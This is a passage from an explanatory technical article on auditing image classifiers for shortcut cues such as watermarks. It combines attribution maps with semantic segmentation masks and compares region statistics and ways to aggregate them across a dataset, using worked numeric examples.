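# Measuring where image classifiers attend by combining attribution maps with semantic segmentation

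## Attribution maps, segmentation masks and why they are combined

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "horse" or "car". The scores don't show which parts of the picture they depend on. Researchers often look for those parts with an attribution map, which scores each pixel by its influence on the classifier's output for that picture. Many papers call it a saliency map or a heatmap. The map doesn't identify objects, so to learn whether the high scores lie on the horse or on the fence behind it, someone has to look at the picture, or a second program has to mark which pixels belong to each in what are called segmentation masks. Researchers can then add up or average the attribution inside each mask, and then across many pictures, to summarize thousands of maps in a short table.

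In an example that recurs throughout this literature, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of the image statistically and feeds the summary to a linear model. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in twenty categories. The two classifiers did about equally well on horses, with an average precision (a measure of how well a classifier ranks the horse pictures above the rest) of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector model. The network's attribution fell on horse and rider, but the Fisher vector model's fell largely on a copyright watermark found at the bottom or bottom left of about a fifth of the horse photographs. The watermark's position varies a little because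 some photographs are portrait and some landscape. The Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse in a picture after the researchers edited the watermark out, and it classified a picture of a sports car as a horse after they pasted the watermark onto it.

The watermark is a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions where people intend to use the model. Relying on a shortcut is also called the Clever Hans effect, after a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review of such cases, lists backgrounds, textures and watermarks in ordinary photographs, and hospital identifiers and scanner properties in medical images. It is not always clear whether a cue is a shortcut or a fair clue. The Fisher vector model also recognised boats mainly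 by the water beneath them, which is decent evidence of a boat but is absent when the boat is in dry dock. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) point out in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that the judgement often depends on what one expects of the model and on expert knowledge of the field.

### From a class score to a map

*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a recognition model as a backbone that turns pixels into features, followed by a head that turns the features into a prediction. For an image $x$, $f_c(x)$ is the raw score the model gives to class $c$. Most networks then convert these scores into probabilities that sum to 1. An attribution map explains either the score or the probability of one class for one image. The choice matters because the probability of "horse" can rise simply because the evidence for "cow" has fallen,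 so a map of the probability mixes evidence about the two classes.

The simplest of the common methods is gradient times input. The gradient measures how fast the score changes when pixel $p$ changes slightly, and the method multiplies it by the pixel's value:

$$A_p = x_p \, \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_p}$$

For a colour image, a pixel's attribution is the sum of the results for its three colour channels. In a linear model, this sum is exactly what the pixel contributes to the score. A deep network is not linear, so the gradient describes its behaviour only for images very close to the original. If the score has levelled off, so that a bit more mane makes no difference, the gradient on the mane is close to zero even though the score would drop sharply without the mane.

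Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image $x'$, often plain black, to the real one:

$$A_p = (x_p - x'_p)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_p}\,dt$$

In practice, a program approximates the integral with dozens or hundreds of steps. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets a score of zero whatever its role in the picture, because the first factor is zero.

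Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced, works backwards from the output. It treats the class score as a quantity of "relevance" and hands it down layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. Each neuron $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the neurons $i$ that feed it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$, typically activation times weight:

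$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

If a neuron holds relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The rule has many variants. One adds a small constant to the denominator for stability, another gives more weight to positive contributions, and Anders and colleagues use three different rules at different depths of the same network. The choice of rule affects how the map looks. Lapuschkin and colleagues had to spread relevance evenly over each image patch at the last step for the Fisher vector model, so its maps are visibly coarser than the network's.

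Grad-CAM (Selvaraju and colleagues, 2017) stops short of the pixels. It takes a late convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of small grids $F^k$, each recording where in the image some feature occurs. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score over that grid's $Z$ cells, adds the grids up and discards negative values:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial F^k_{uv}}, \qquad G_{uv} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k F^k_{uv}\Big)$$

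The program then enlarges the result to the size of the image. Many networks reduce a 224 by 224 pixel image to a 7 by 7 grid at this depth, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels and can be taller than a line of small print.

Two further approaches need no access to the network's internals. Occlusion covers a patch of the image, for instance with grey, and records how far the score drops. Shapley methods, which come from game theory, average the change in score from adding a patch or region to every possible combination of the others. With $n$ regions there are $2^n$ combinations, so software usually samples them.

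### Completeness

Some of these maps have a property that makes them much easier to add up. A map is complete when its pixel scores sum to the output it explains, or to the difference between that output and the output for a baseline:

$$\sum_p A_p = f_c(x) \quad\text{or}\quad \sum_p A_p = f_c(x) - f_c(x')$$

Integrated gradients satisfies the second version, up to the error in approximating the integral. LRP is designed to satisfy the first, with small losses in some variants. Shapley values are also complete, relative to the score when every region is absent. Gradient times input is complete only in special cases, such as ReLU networks without constant terms. Grad-CAM and occlusion are not complete in general. *Global Saliency* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2019) measured the attribution on ink marks in photographs of skin lesions. It used a "competitive" variant of gradient times input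 because earlier work suggested that this variant is complete in practice.

Lapuschkin and colleagues note that if one divides a complete map into regions and sums the relevance in each, the regional totals add up to the model's output. A horse score of 8 might break down into 4 on the animal, 3 on the watermark and 1 on the rest. Without completeness, a value of 3 in one image may not be on the same scale as a value of 3 in the next, and Pfau and colleagues recommend normalising such maps first. Completeness fixes only the total, however, so many different maps can have the same sum, including quite misleading ones.

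### Masks and named segments

Semantic segmentation assigns a category name to every pixel of an image. The mask for a category is an array of the same size as the image, with 1 for each pixel in that category and 0 elsewhere. A segment is a mask together with its name. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) represents each image as a list of segments and allows them to overlap, so that a pixel can belong to both "eyes" and "head". This is convenient, but the account above does not hold for overlapping segments, because a pixel in two segments counts towards both totals, and the segment totals can then add up to more than the total for the image.

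### Why inspecting maps one by one does not scale

People usually inspect attribution maps by eye. This is reasonable for one doubtful prediction, but a small sample of maps is weak evidence about a classifier's general behaviour. If a shortcut is present in 1% of the pictures, someone who inspects fifty maps at random has about a 60% chance of never seeing it. A cue as frequent as the horse watermark is much easier to find (a sample of ten maps misses it about one time in nine), but the reviewer would still have to recognise it as a pattern. Hinns and Martens add that a map may fail to show a shortcut in a given picture even when the model consistently relies on it. Modern datasets also contain millions of images, far more than a person can inspect. Pfau and colleagues also object that the result depends on the reviewer's subjective judgement.

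Showing that a model avoids such cues is harder still. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that individual heatmaps cannot show that a model does so consistently. In the PASCAL VOC work, for example, the researchers had made the photographs square by repeating the pixels at the border. The deep network that recognised horses properly had partly learned to detect aeroplanes by the uniform blue strips this produced. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected heatmaps for all twenty categories by eye without noticing.

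### Averaging and clustering by position

Averaging a category's maps pixel by pixel can reveal a feature that stays in nearly the same place across images, as the horse watermark does. The Fisher vector model's average map for horses shows relevance concentrated along the bottom and in the bottom left corner. The average is much less informative for ships. A deep network's individual maps highlight the wheelhouse of one ship, the sails of another and the bow of a third, but their average is a blob in the middle of the frame, where photographers usually put ships.

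A cue that changes position between pictures is even harder to see in an average attribution map. Hinns and Martens built a small test set with such a cue, using photographs of horses and zebras with a watermark in a randomly chosen corner of the zebra pictures. Suppose a fifth of the pictures carry the mark. If it were always in the same corner, the average map would keep a fifth of the attribution that the mark receives in a single picture. When the mark is spread evenly over four corners, the map keeps only a twentieth in each, while the attribution on the animals still accumulates near the centre.

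Clustering the maps is a better alternative because it keeps a minority pattern from being lost in the average. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in the same 2019 paper, does this. It starts from the LRP maps of all pictures in a category and shrinks each to a 20-by-20 grid by summing the relevance within cells. It then links every map to its nearest neighbours, about $\log n$ of them for $n$ pictures, and represents the resulting network by a matrix called the graph Laplacian (in its simplest form $L = D - W$, where $W$ records the links and $D$ counts them for each map). If the maps fall into entirely separate groups, the number of zero eigenvalues of this matrix equals the number of groups. In real data there are links between groups, so the analyst looks instead for a run of eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump. A person then inspects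 the few resulting groups.

SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector model's horse maps into four groups: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the watermark in portrait pictures, and the watermark in landscape pictures. It also revealed the aeroplane padding. Grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 gave much the same results as 20 by 20. Anders and colleagues later extended the method to very large datasets, with an automatic score that ranks categories by how cleanly their maps separate.

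Hinns and Martens object that SpRAy groups maps by where the attribution lies, regardless of what the image shows there. They argue that a watermark appearing in different places would probably produce a separate cluster for each place. They did not test this prediction by running SpRAy on their zebra pictures, but the horse result gives it some support. There, pictures with the same watermark fell into two clusters, apparently because the shape of the photograph changes where the mark sits. Two clusters do little harm, since anyone who opens both will see the same watermark, but a rare cue that appears in many positions might be split into clusters too small to notice. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* reports a coloured-digit test in which SpRAy cleanly separated the zeros that a model recognised by their red colour from those it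 recognised by shape. The digits in that dataset are all in the middle of the frame, so the test does not address the objection.

### Counting by name

Papers in this area often use phrases such as "attends to" or "focuses on" to describe a model. Attention here means only where the attribution falls. It is unrelated to human gaze, since a classifier receives all the pixels at once. It also differs from the attention weights of a transformer, a network design in which each layer computes how strongly every image patch uses information from the others. Those weights are intermediate steps in the computation. Researchers can display them as a heatmap, and Hinns and Martens accept such heatmaps as input, but the heatmaps are then candidate attribution maps that need the same checking as the rest.

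The combined method computes an attribution map for every picture in the dataset, obtains named masks for the same pictures, then sums or averages the attribution inside each mask and pools the figures by name. A watermark in the top left of one picture and the bottom right of another counts towards the same entry because the mask moves with it. Pfau and colleagues did this for a single region under the name global saliency, and Hinns and Martens extended it to a whole list of regions at once in their Segment Attribution Tables. However, the method can only count regions that already have a mask and a name. SpRAy needs neither, which is how it found the aeroplane padding, a region that hardly anyone would have thought to list.

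## Turning one map and one mask into a number

A region statistic combines an image's attribution map with the mask of one segment to give a single number. Several are in common use, and they can rank the segments of an image in opposite orders. Suppose a picture of a horse with a watermark has 100 pixels, and its attribution scores are all positive and add up to 100. The watermark covers 4 pixels with a total score of 12, the horse's body covers 46 pixels with a total of 46, and the background covers 50 pixels with a total of 42. Some statistics also depend on how the scores vary within a segment, so suppose that each watermark pixel scores 3, six pixels on the horse's face score 4 each, the other 40 body pixels score 0.55 each, and each background pixel scores 0.84.

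In the formulas below, $S$ is the set of pixels in a segment, $|S|$ is the number of pixels in it, $N$ is the number of pixels in the image and $A_p$ is the attribution of pixel $p$.

### Mean attribution and attribution share

For their study of ink marks on skin photographs, Pfau and colleagues used the mean attribution:

$$\bar{A}_S = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{p \in S} A_p$$

The average pixel receives an attribution of 3.0 in the watermark segment, 1.0 in the body and 0.84 in the background, so the watermark ranks first.

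The mean keeps the units of the map, so it is hard to interpret on its own. If every score in the map doubles, so does the mean. In a complete map the total is tied to the model's output, so a higher class score tends to raise the means, and doubling the picture's width and height divides them by about four. Hinns and Martens point out that a segment's mean of 15 is meaningful only when compared with the mean for another segment or another version of the model. Their tables therefore also rank the segments within each image, which removes the units but hides how far apart the means are. The body and the background would rank second and third whether their means were 1.0 and 0.84 or 1.0 and 0.01.

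Another remedy, which comes from eye-tracking research, is to subtract the map's average from every score and divide by the standard deviation before taking the mean. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package for testing attribution methods on time series, includes this version of the mean, and the arithmetic is the same for images. The example map has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.89, so the watermark scores 2.2, the body 0 and the background −0.18.

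The attribution share has no units to begin with:

$$a_S = \frac{\sum_{p \in S} A_p}{\sum_{p} A_p}$$

A segment's share is the fraction of the image's total attribution that falls in that segment: 0.12 for the watermark, 0.46 for the body and 0.42 for the background. If the segments cover the image without overlapping, their shares add up to 1, so we can say that 42% of the attribution falls on the background.

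The share of attribution inside the mask has several names. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, call it relevance mass accuracy and use it to test attribution methods on computer-generated scenes, where they know which object the correct answer depends on. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, call it saliency precision. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), a paper on medical images, instead reports the share outside the mask and calls it the false positive attribution rate. The same name can also refer to different quantities. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) uses "attribution mass ratio" for two measures that divide the image into regions in different ways, and warns against comparing their values.

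The shares put the body first and the watermark last, the reverse of what one would want from a search for shortcuts. The reason is area. If a map spread its attribution evenly over the image, each segment's share would equal its area share,

$$f_S = \frac{|S|}{N}$$

which is 0.04 for the watermark, 0.46 for the body and 0.50 for the background. (This $f$ is unrelated to the class score $f_c$.) The body's share of 0.46 is therefore exactly what an even spread would give it, while the watermark has three times as much as its area would predict.

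Even with the area effect, the share correctly describes how the output is divided among regions if the map is complete. The background then accounts for 42% of the output being explained, and many weak contributions over a large region can add up to more than a few strong ones on a small mark. A large share becomes misleading when it is read as a sign that the classifier singles the region out.

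A few extreme scores can also distort the share. Suppose one background pixel in the example scores 100 more than before, perhaps because of noise in the gradient. The background's share rises from 0.42 to 0.71, and the watermark's falls from 0.12 to 0.06, although the watermark's scores have not changed. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) reports this problem in a comparison of how well attribution methods locate the main object in photographs from ImageNet, a large benchmark. Plain gradient maps ranked best for one standard network when judged by the share inside a box around the object, because a few pixels with extreme scores dominated the sum.

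### Statistics that use only the ranking of pixels

One way to limit the effect of extreme scores is to count high-scoring pixels instead of adding up their scores. Let $P_n$ be the $n$% of pixels with the highest attribution. The peak share of a segment is the part of them that lies inside it:

$$\text{peak share} = \frac{|P_n \cap S|}{|P_n|}$$

In the example, the top 10% consists of the six face pixels and the four watermark pixels, so the peak share is 0.6 for the body, 0.4 for the watermark and 0 for the background. The stray background pixel described above would push one watermark pixel out of the top ten and reduce the watermark's peak share to 0.3, a much smaller change than in its attribution share, which would halve.

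The drawback is that the result depends on $n$. The watermark's peak share is 0 for the top 5% of pixels, 0.4 for the top 10% and 0.2 for the top 20%. In the top 20%, the background overtakes the body, 0.5 to 0.3, because the pixels ranked 11th to 20th are all background. A small segment's size also limits its peak share. The watermark has only four pixels, so 0.4 is the highest share of the top ten it could have.

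Pfau and colleagues used the top 2% and expected the choice between mean and peak share to make little difference. This was true for Grad-CAM maps, but the two statistics disagreed for their competitive gradient times input maps. In the original training data, ink was more common with some diagnoses than with others. The means on ink varied more between diagnoses in the model trained on this data than in a model trained on data without that imbalance. The peak shares did not show this difference, and the researchers could not explain why. Yet in a preliminary test of whether attribution on ink predicts the model's mistakes, the peak share of those same maps did best. A conclusion that holds for only one of the two statistics therefore needs more support.

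For a box of $n$ pixels, *Restricting the Flow* measured the fraction of the image's $n$ highest-scoring pixels that lay inside the box. The plain gradient maps that had come first by attribution share scored 0.259 on this measure, the lowest of any method tested on that network except random maps, which scored 0.167. Arras and colleagues apply the same calculation to masks and call it relevance rank accuracy. The maximum is 1 for a segment of any size, but a small segment can score low even if its pixels rank just below the top. The watermark in the example scores 0 because the four highest-scoring pixels are all on the horse's face.

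The pointing game, an older test, checks only whether the map's highest-scoring pixel lies in the segment. Arras and colleagues mention earlier work showing that always pointing to the centre of the image does well on this test, because photographers tend to put the subject there. Centred subjects can also raise the other statistics if a map favours the centre for any reason.

### Overlap after thresholding

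Intersection over union (IoU) comes from research on segmentation, where it measures how closely a predicted outline matches a true one. To use it on an attribution map, one first chooses a threshold and keeps the set $B$ of pixels that reach it. Then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap S|}{|B \cup S|}$$

A score of 1 requires $B$ and the segment to be identical. Moayeri and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5 on maps whose scores run from 0 to 1. (As printed, the formula in their appendix adds the two areas without subtracting the overlap, so a perfect match would score 0.5.) In the example, a threshold at half the maximum puts the same ten pixels as before in $B$. The watermark's IoU is 4/10, or 0.4, because its four pixels are all in $B$ along with six others. The body's is 6/50, or 0.12, and the background's is 0.

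The body's low figure shows why IoU is a flawed measure of what a classifier uses. Even if all the attribution fell on the horse's face, the body's IoU would be only 6/46, or 0.13, because 40 of its pixels would have no attribution. Arras and colleagues object that a map must cover the whole object to get a high IoU, whereas a classifier may need only part of it. *What You See is What You Classify* (2022) reports IoU for its own maps but gives the same warning, with a face and a whole body as its example.

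The choice of threshold affects IoU as much as the choice of $n$ affects the peak share. Lowering the threshold from half the maximum to a fifth brings in all the background pixels and raises the background's IoU from 0 to 0.83. *What You See is What You Classify* uses no threshold. When every score lies between 0 and 1, the intersection is the sum over all pixels of the smaller of the map and mask values, and the union is the sum of the larger. With the example map divided by its maximum, this version gives 0.19 for the body, 0.16 for the background and 0.12 for the watermark, so the watermark falls from first place to last. The paper also reports the scores of trivial maps, such as one that marks every pixel equally. These are useful for comparison because a map that marks the whole image at full strength has an IoU equal to the segment's share of the image area. For the body that is 0.46,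 almost four times the thresholded example map's 0.12.

### Correcting for size

The most direct correction divides a share by the area share. *Interpretable Semantic Photo Geolocation* (Theiner, Müller-Budack and Ewerth, 2021) does this for a network that estimates where a photograph was taken, because large regions such as sky and ground would otherwise score highest. Its "concept influence" is the peak share for the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels, divided by $f$. With the top ten pixels of the example, the watermark scores 10, the body 1.3 and the background 0. The paper takes a score of 1 or less to mean little or no influence on the prediction. That goes too far, because the background in the example scores 0 but holds 42% of the attribution.

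One can divide the ordinary attribution share by $f$ in the same way. The result is the segment's mean attribution divided by the mean for the whole image:

$$\frac{a_S}{f_S} = \frac{\bar{A}_S}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_p A_p}$$

This gives 3.0, 1.0 and 0.84. These match the means only because the average score in the example is 1. Unlike the mean, the ratio would stay the same if every score doubled.

Ratios are hard to compare across segments because the maximum possible ratio depends on the segment's size. The ratio for a segment with area share $f$ can't exceed $1/f$, so the body's ratio is at most 2.2, while the watermark's could reach 25. Very small segments can also reach high ratios by chance, since one bright pixel raises their mean considerably. Theiner and colleagues leave out any segment that covers less than 5% of the image. This is sensible for a study of scenery, but it would exclude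 the watermark, which covers 4%.

An earlier measure, from *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015), divides the mean relevance outside an object's bounding box by the mean relevance inside it, so a high value indicates more use of context. If each segment is treated as the box, the ratio is 0.31 for the watermark, 1.0 for the body and 1.38 for the background. The ratio has no upper limit, and *Illuminating Salient Contributions in Neuron Activation with Attribution Equilibrium* (2022) notes that it can diverge when a map has both positive and negative scores but no positive scores inside the mask. Moayeri and colleagues also compare the two means. They describe their measure as a difference, but their printed formula is a ratio.

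Kobs and Hotho (2022), in *On Background Bias in Deep Metric Learning*, wanted a score with fixed reference points. They studied networks that retrieve pictures of the same item, and needed to compare the attribution on main objects of different sizes. A map wholly inside the object should score 1 and a uniform map should score 0, whatever the object's size. Their size-corrected score is

$$s = \frac{a - f}{1 - f}$$

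where $a$ and $f$ are the segment's attribution share and area share. The numerator is how far the share exceeds what an even spread would give, and the denominator is the most by which it could exceed it. For the watermark this is (0.12 − 0.04)/0.96, or 0.083. For the body it is 0, and for the background (0.42 − 0.50)/0.50, or −0.16. The watermark again comes first.

A positive score can be read as the fraction of the attribution that goes to the region alone, if the rest is spread evenly over the whole picture. For the watermark, 8.3% of the attribution would go to it alone and the other 91.7% would be spread evenly. The watermark would also receive 4% of the evenly spread part, or about 3.7% of the total, which brings its share to 12%.

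The size-corrected score can rank segments differently from the mean, because the mean measures intensity and the score also depends on the amount of attribution. Suppose 14 units of attribution move from the background to the body. The watermark's mean stays at 3.0, well above the body's 1.3, but the body's size-corrected score rises to 0.26, about three times the watermark's 0.083. In this case, the mean or the ratio would better suit someone looking for small, intense cues.

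Negative scores need more care. Kobs and Hotho give the range of the score as everything from minus infinity to 1, but a segment of a given size has a definite floor. The lowest possible attribution share is 0, which gives

$$s_{\min} = \frac{-f}{1-f}$$

The lowest possible score is −0.042 for the watermark, −0.85 for the body and −1 for the background. A watermark that received no attribution would therefore score closer to zero than the background, which scores −0.16 despite receiving 42% of the total attribution. Negative scores are thus not comparable between segments of different sizes. One fix, which Kobs and Hotho do not propose, is to divide by $f$ instead of $1-f$ when the score is negative. The lowest possible score is then −1 for every segment, so the ignored watermark scores −1 and the background still scores −0.16.

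The asymmetry also appears between the scores of a segment and of everything outside it. The watermark scores 0.083 and the rest of the picture scores −2, although both scores come from the same division of the attribution. Kobs and Hotho take a negative score for the main object to mean that the model attends more to the background than to the object. This is true of attribution per pixel, but not necessarily of total attribution. An object that fills 80% of a picture and receives 70% of the attribution scores −0.5, even though it receives more than twice as much attribution as the background.

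### Positive and negative attribution

The scores in the example so far are all positive, but many attribution methods also give negative scores to pixels that count against the class. In a sheep photograph in *Analyzing Classifiers*, the grass had positive relevance for the Fisher vector model and a human face had negative relevance. An analyst then has to decide whether positive and negative scores should cancel.

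Hinns and Martens average the scores in a segment and then take the absolute value, so positive and negative scores cancel. *Attribution Through the Decoder* takes each pixel's absolute value before averaging, which prevents this. For example, suppose one segment has four pixels that score +4, +4, −4 and −4, and another has four pixels that all score +1. Taking the absolute value after averaging gives the first segment 0 and the second 1. Taking it before averaging gives them 4 and 1, which reverses their order. A third option is to set negative scores to zero before averaging, which gives 2 and 1.

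Hinns and Martens want segments whose pixels consistently favour one decision to rank above segments with mixed, noisy signs. *Attribution Through the Decoder* uses absolute values because it tests whether a method finds the right location, regardless of the direction of influence. In a complete map, the signed sum is the segment's net contribution to the output, so positive and negative values should cancel. But a net contribution of zero can hide two strong opposing influences, such as a horse's head that supports "horse" and stripes on its flank that count against it. Altering only one of them could still change the prediction.

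Cancellation also brings back a size effect. Suppose a map is pure noise, with every pixel scoring +1 or −1 at random. Averaging first and then taking the absolute value gives a four-pixel segment a score of 0.375 on average, but a 50-pixel segment only about 0.11, because more of the noise cancels in the larger one. A small watermark could rank above the background without any real signal. Taking absolute values first would give both segments exactly 1, which avoids the size effect but leaves all the noise in the score.

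Computing the attribution share requires first deciding how to treat negative scores. If the scores in one segment sum to +60 and those in the rest of the image sum to −50, the signed total is 10 and the shares are 6 and −5, which can't be read as fractions of the total. The size-corrected score is also no longer capped at 1. Kobs and Hotho define their score only for maps without negative values. If all the scores in each part have the same sign, using absolute values gives shares of 0.55 and 0.45, while dropping the negative scores gives 1 and 0.

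Colour adds a choice about how to combine scores, because most methods score the red, green and blue values of a pixel separately. If those scores are +3, −2 and −1, their sum is 0 and the sum of their absolute values is 6. Arras and colleagues found no consensus on which rule to use. They tried ten, four of which discard negative values first, and reported the best one for each attribution method and each statistic, which they could identify because their benchmark includes the right answer. Someone auditing an ordinary classifier doesn't have that answer, and should choose the rule before looking at the results.

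### Choosing a statistic

The table gives the five main statistics for the example, with the question each one suits.

| Statistic | Question | Watermark | Body | Background |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean attribution | How much attribution does an average pixel of the segment receive? | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.84 |
| Attribution share | How does the total divide among the segments? | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
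| Peak share, top 10% | Where are the highest-scoring pixels? | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| IoU, threshold at half the maximum | Do the high-scoring pixels match the outline of the segment? | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Size-corrected score | Does the segment receive more than its area would predict? | 0.083 | 0 | −0.16 |

The peak share is worth adding when a map has extreme scores. IoU is mainly useful when the aim is to find or outline an object, and is a poor measure of whether a classifier uses part of that object.

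A report on a classifier should give at least an attribution share and a size-corrected score. The share alone does not show whether 12% is a lot for that segment. The size-corrected score alone hides how much attribution is involved, since a segment that covers half the picture and receives 54% of the attribution scores 0.08, almost the same as the watermark. For a single image, the two figures together even allow a reader to work out the area share, as long as the score is below 1:

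$$f = \frac{a - s}{1 - s}$$

A share of 0.12 and a score of 0.083 mean that the watermark covers 0.04 of the image. Its pixels therefore receive 0.12 / 0.04 = 3 times the average attribution.

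## Combining the numbers across a dataset

To describe a classifier's behaviour over a dataset, an analyst computes a region statistic for every image and combines the results, usually by averaging. The average is meaningful only if the figures are on the same scale, and raw attribution scores usually aren't. The analyst also has to decide how to handle images that lack the segment being measured. For example, most horse pictures have no watermark.

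### Why raw scores are not on one scale

An attribution method scores each image independently. Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, combined explanations of text classifiers and pointed out that the size of a score depends on how many features share the total and on the value of the prediction. The same applies to a complete attribution map. Suppose a watermark receives 12% of the attribution in two horse pictures, the first with a class score of 8 and the second with a class score of 2. The watermark's total attribution is 0.96 in the first and 0.24 in the second, so a plain average gives the first picture four times the weight of the second.

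Attribution scales also differ between models. Doubling all the weights and biases in a network's last layer doubles every class score. The classes stay in the same order, so the predictions don't change, but a map of the class score has twice as much attribution on every pixel.

Pfau and colleagues tested whether equally confident models produce attribution on the same scale. They compared two of their skin-lesion classifiers, one trained only on photographs with ink and the other on a set in which ink was equally common with every diagnosis. In a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, explained below, the two models' confidence distributions did not differ significantly (P = 0.67), but their attribution distributions did (P < 0.0001). They therefore advise normalising each model's scores separately, even when the models are equally confident.

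The advice is sensible, although the test doesn't show where the difference comes from. Pfau and colleagues reasoned that if two models have the same confidence distribution and their maps are complete, their attribution on an artefact such as ink will also have the same distribution. Completeness guarantees the same distribution only for the total attribution over the whole image. Two equally confident models can put different amounts of attribution on the ink, and an audit should preserve that difference. The scaling factor should therefore come from the whole map, not the ink pixels alone.

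The differences between attribution methods are larger still. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared thirteen methods on eight networks. To make the maps comparable, they took the absolute value of every score and then rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1:

$$A'_p = \frac{A_p - \min A}{\max A - \min A}$$

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), another comparison of methods, also normalises each map but keeps only the positive scores, because methods such as Grad-CAM produce no negative ones. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) divides each map by the square root of its average squared score, which makes the average squared score 1.

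Rescaling a map to run from 0 to 1 can change the attribution shares because it subtracts the minimum score. Dividing by a constant alone would leave them unchanged. In the 100-pixel example from the previous section, where scores run from 0.55 to 4, rescaling raises the watermark's share from 0.12 to 0.22 and lowers the background's from 0.42 to 0.32. The effect is small when the lowest score is close to zero, as it often is in maps of absolute gradients.

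Even on a common scale, attribution methods can give very different results. Nishankar and colleagues measured the share of attribution that fell inside the outline of the main object in 1,000 ImageNet photographs. A uniform map would have scored 0.18 on average. For one network, EfficientViT-B2, the share on the same photographs was 0.27 with Grad-CAM and 0.57 with VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of the image. The share therefore depends on the attribution method as well as the network.

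Using one method throughout only partly solves this, because a method may suit some networks better than others. Grad-CAM's share on the object was 0.60 for MaxViT-S, more than twice its share for EfficientViT-B2. With VarGrad the order was reversed, with 0.44 for MaxViT-S and 0.57 for EfficientViT-B2. A comparison between networks of different designs therefore needs at least two attribution methods.

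### Shares, ranks and Z-scores

Suppose we add a second 100-pixel picture to the example with the horse picture, also with a four-pixel watermark. Its attribution scores average 0.1 instead of 1 and vary a tenth as much. Its watermark has a mean attribution of 0.05, the lowest of the picture's three segments. The table shows the watermark's figures before and after three kinds of normalisation.

| Watermark's figure | Original picture | Faint picture | Average |
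|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean attribution, not normalised | 3.0 | 0.05 | 1.5 |
| Attribution share | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Rank among the three segments | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Z-score over both pictures | 3.2 | −0.6 | 1.3 |

Without normalisation, the average is about half the original picture's value, because the other picture adds very little. Averaging attribution shares gives both pictures equal weight. This is usually what an analyst wants, but a picture classified with low confidence then counts as much as one classified with high confidence. The alternative is to add up the watermark attribution across pictures and divide by the total attribution. The watermarks received 12.2 of the 110 units in the two maps, a pooled share of 0.11. Both the average share of 0.07 and the pooled share of 0.11 could be described as the share of attribution on watermarks, so a report should say which one it gives.

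The ranks that Hinns and Martens use also give the pictures equal weight. However, what a rank means depends on how many segments the picture has. Third place is last among three segments but near the top among twelve.

The standardised mean in the previous section used the average and standard deviation of a single map. For their Z-scores, Pfau and colleagues instead took the average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over all pixels of all images in a dataset:

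$$z_S = \frac{\bar{A}_S - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Doing this separately for each model puts the models on the same scale while preserving the differences between images. The faint picture still counts for less, which is appropriate if stronger maps reflect stronger evidence. But its average pixel has a Z-score of about −0.6, and all three of its segments score below zero, including the one with the most attribution per pixel, so a segment's negative Z-score doesn't mean that the model favours the rest of the picture. The standard deviation is also sensitive to outliers, so a few images with extreme scores bring the other Z-scores closer together.

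For most audits, shares are the easiest of the three to interpret. The analyst should compute the accompanying size-corrected scores for each image before averaging, because segment sizes vary between images. Z-scores are more useful when the strength of the attribution matters.

### How Segment Attribution Tables handle missing segments

Hinns and Martens first make a table for each image, with one row per segment. Each row lists the segment's name, its mean attribution (without its sign) and its rank within the image, where 1 is the highest. It also lists the mask's size, the total attribution and the segment's rough position, such as "top left", so that an analyst can later filter or group the rows. The analyst then stacks the tables and averages the rows that have the same segment name.

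They propose two ways to average when some images lack the segment. Relative aggregation uses only the images in which the segment occurs. Absolute aggregation uses every image and enters a zero where the segment is absent. If $n_k$ of the $n$ images contain segment $k$, and $\bar{A}_{k,i}$ is its mean attribution in image $i$, then

$$\text{relative}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \text{ with } k} \bar{A}_{k,i}, \qquad \text{absolute}_k = \frac{n_k}{n}\,\text{relative}_k$$

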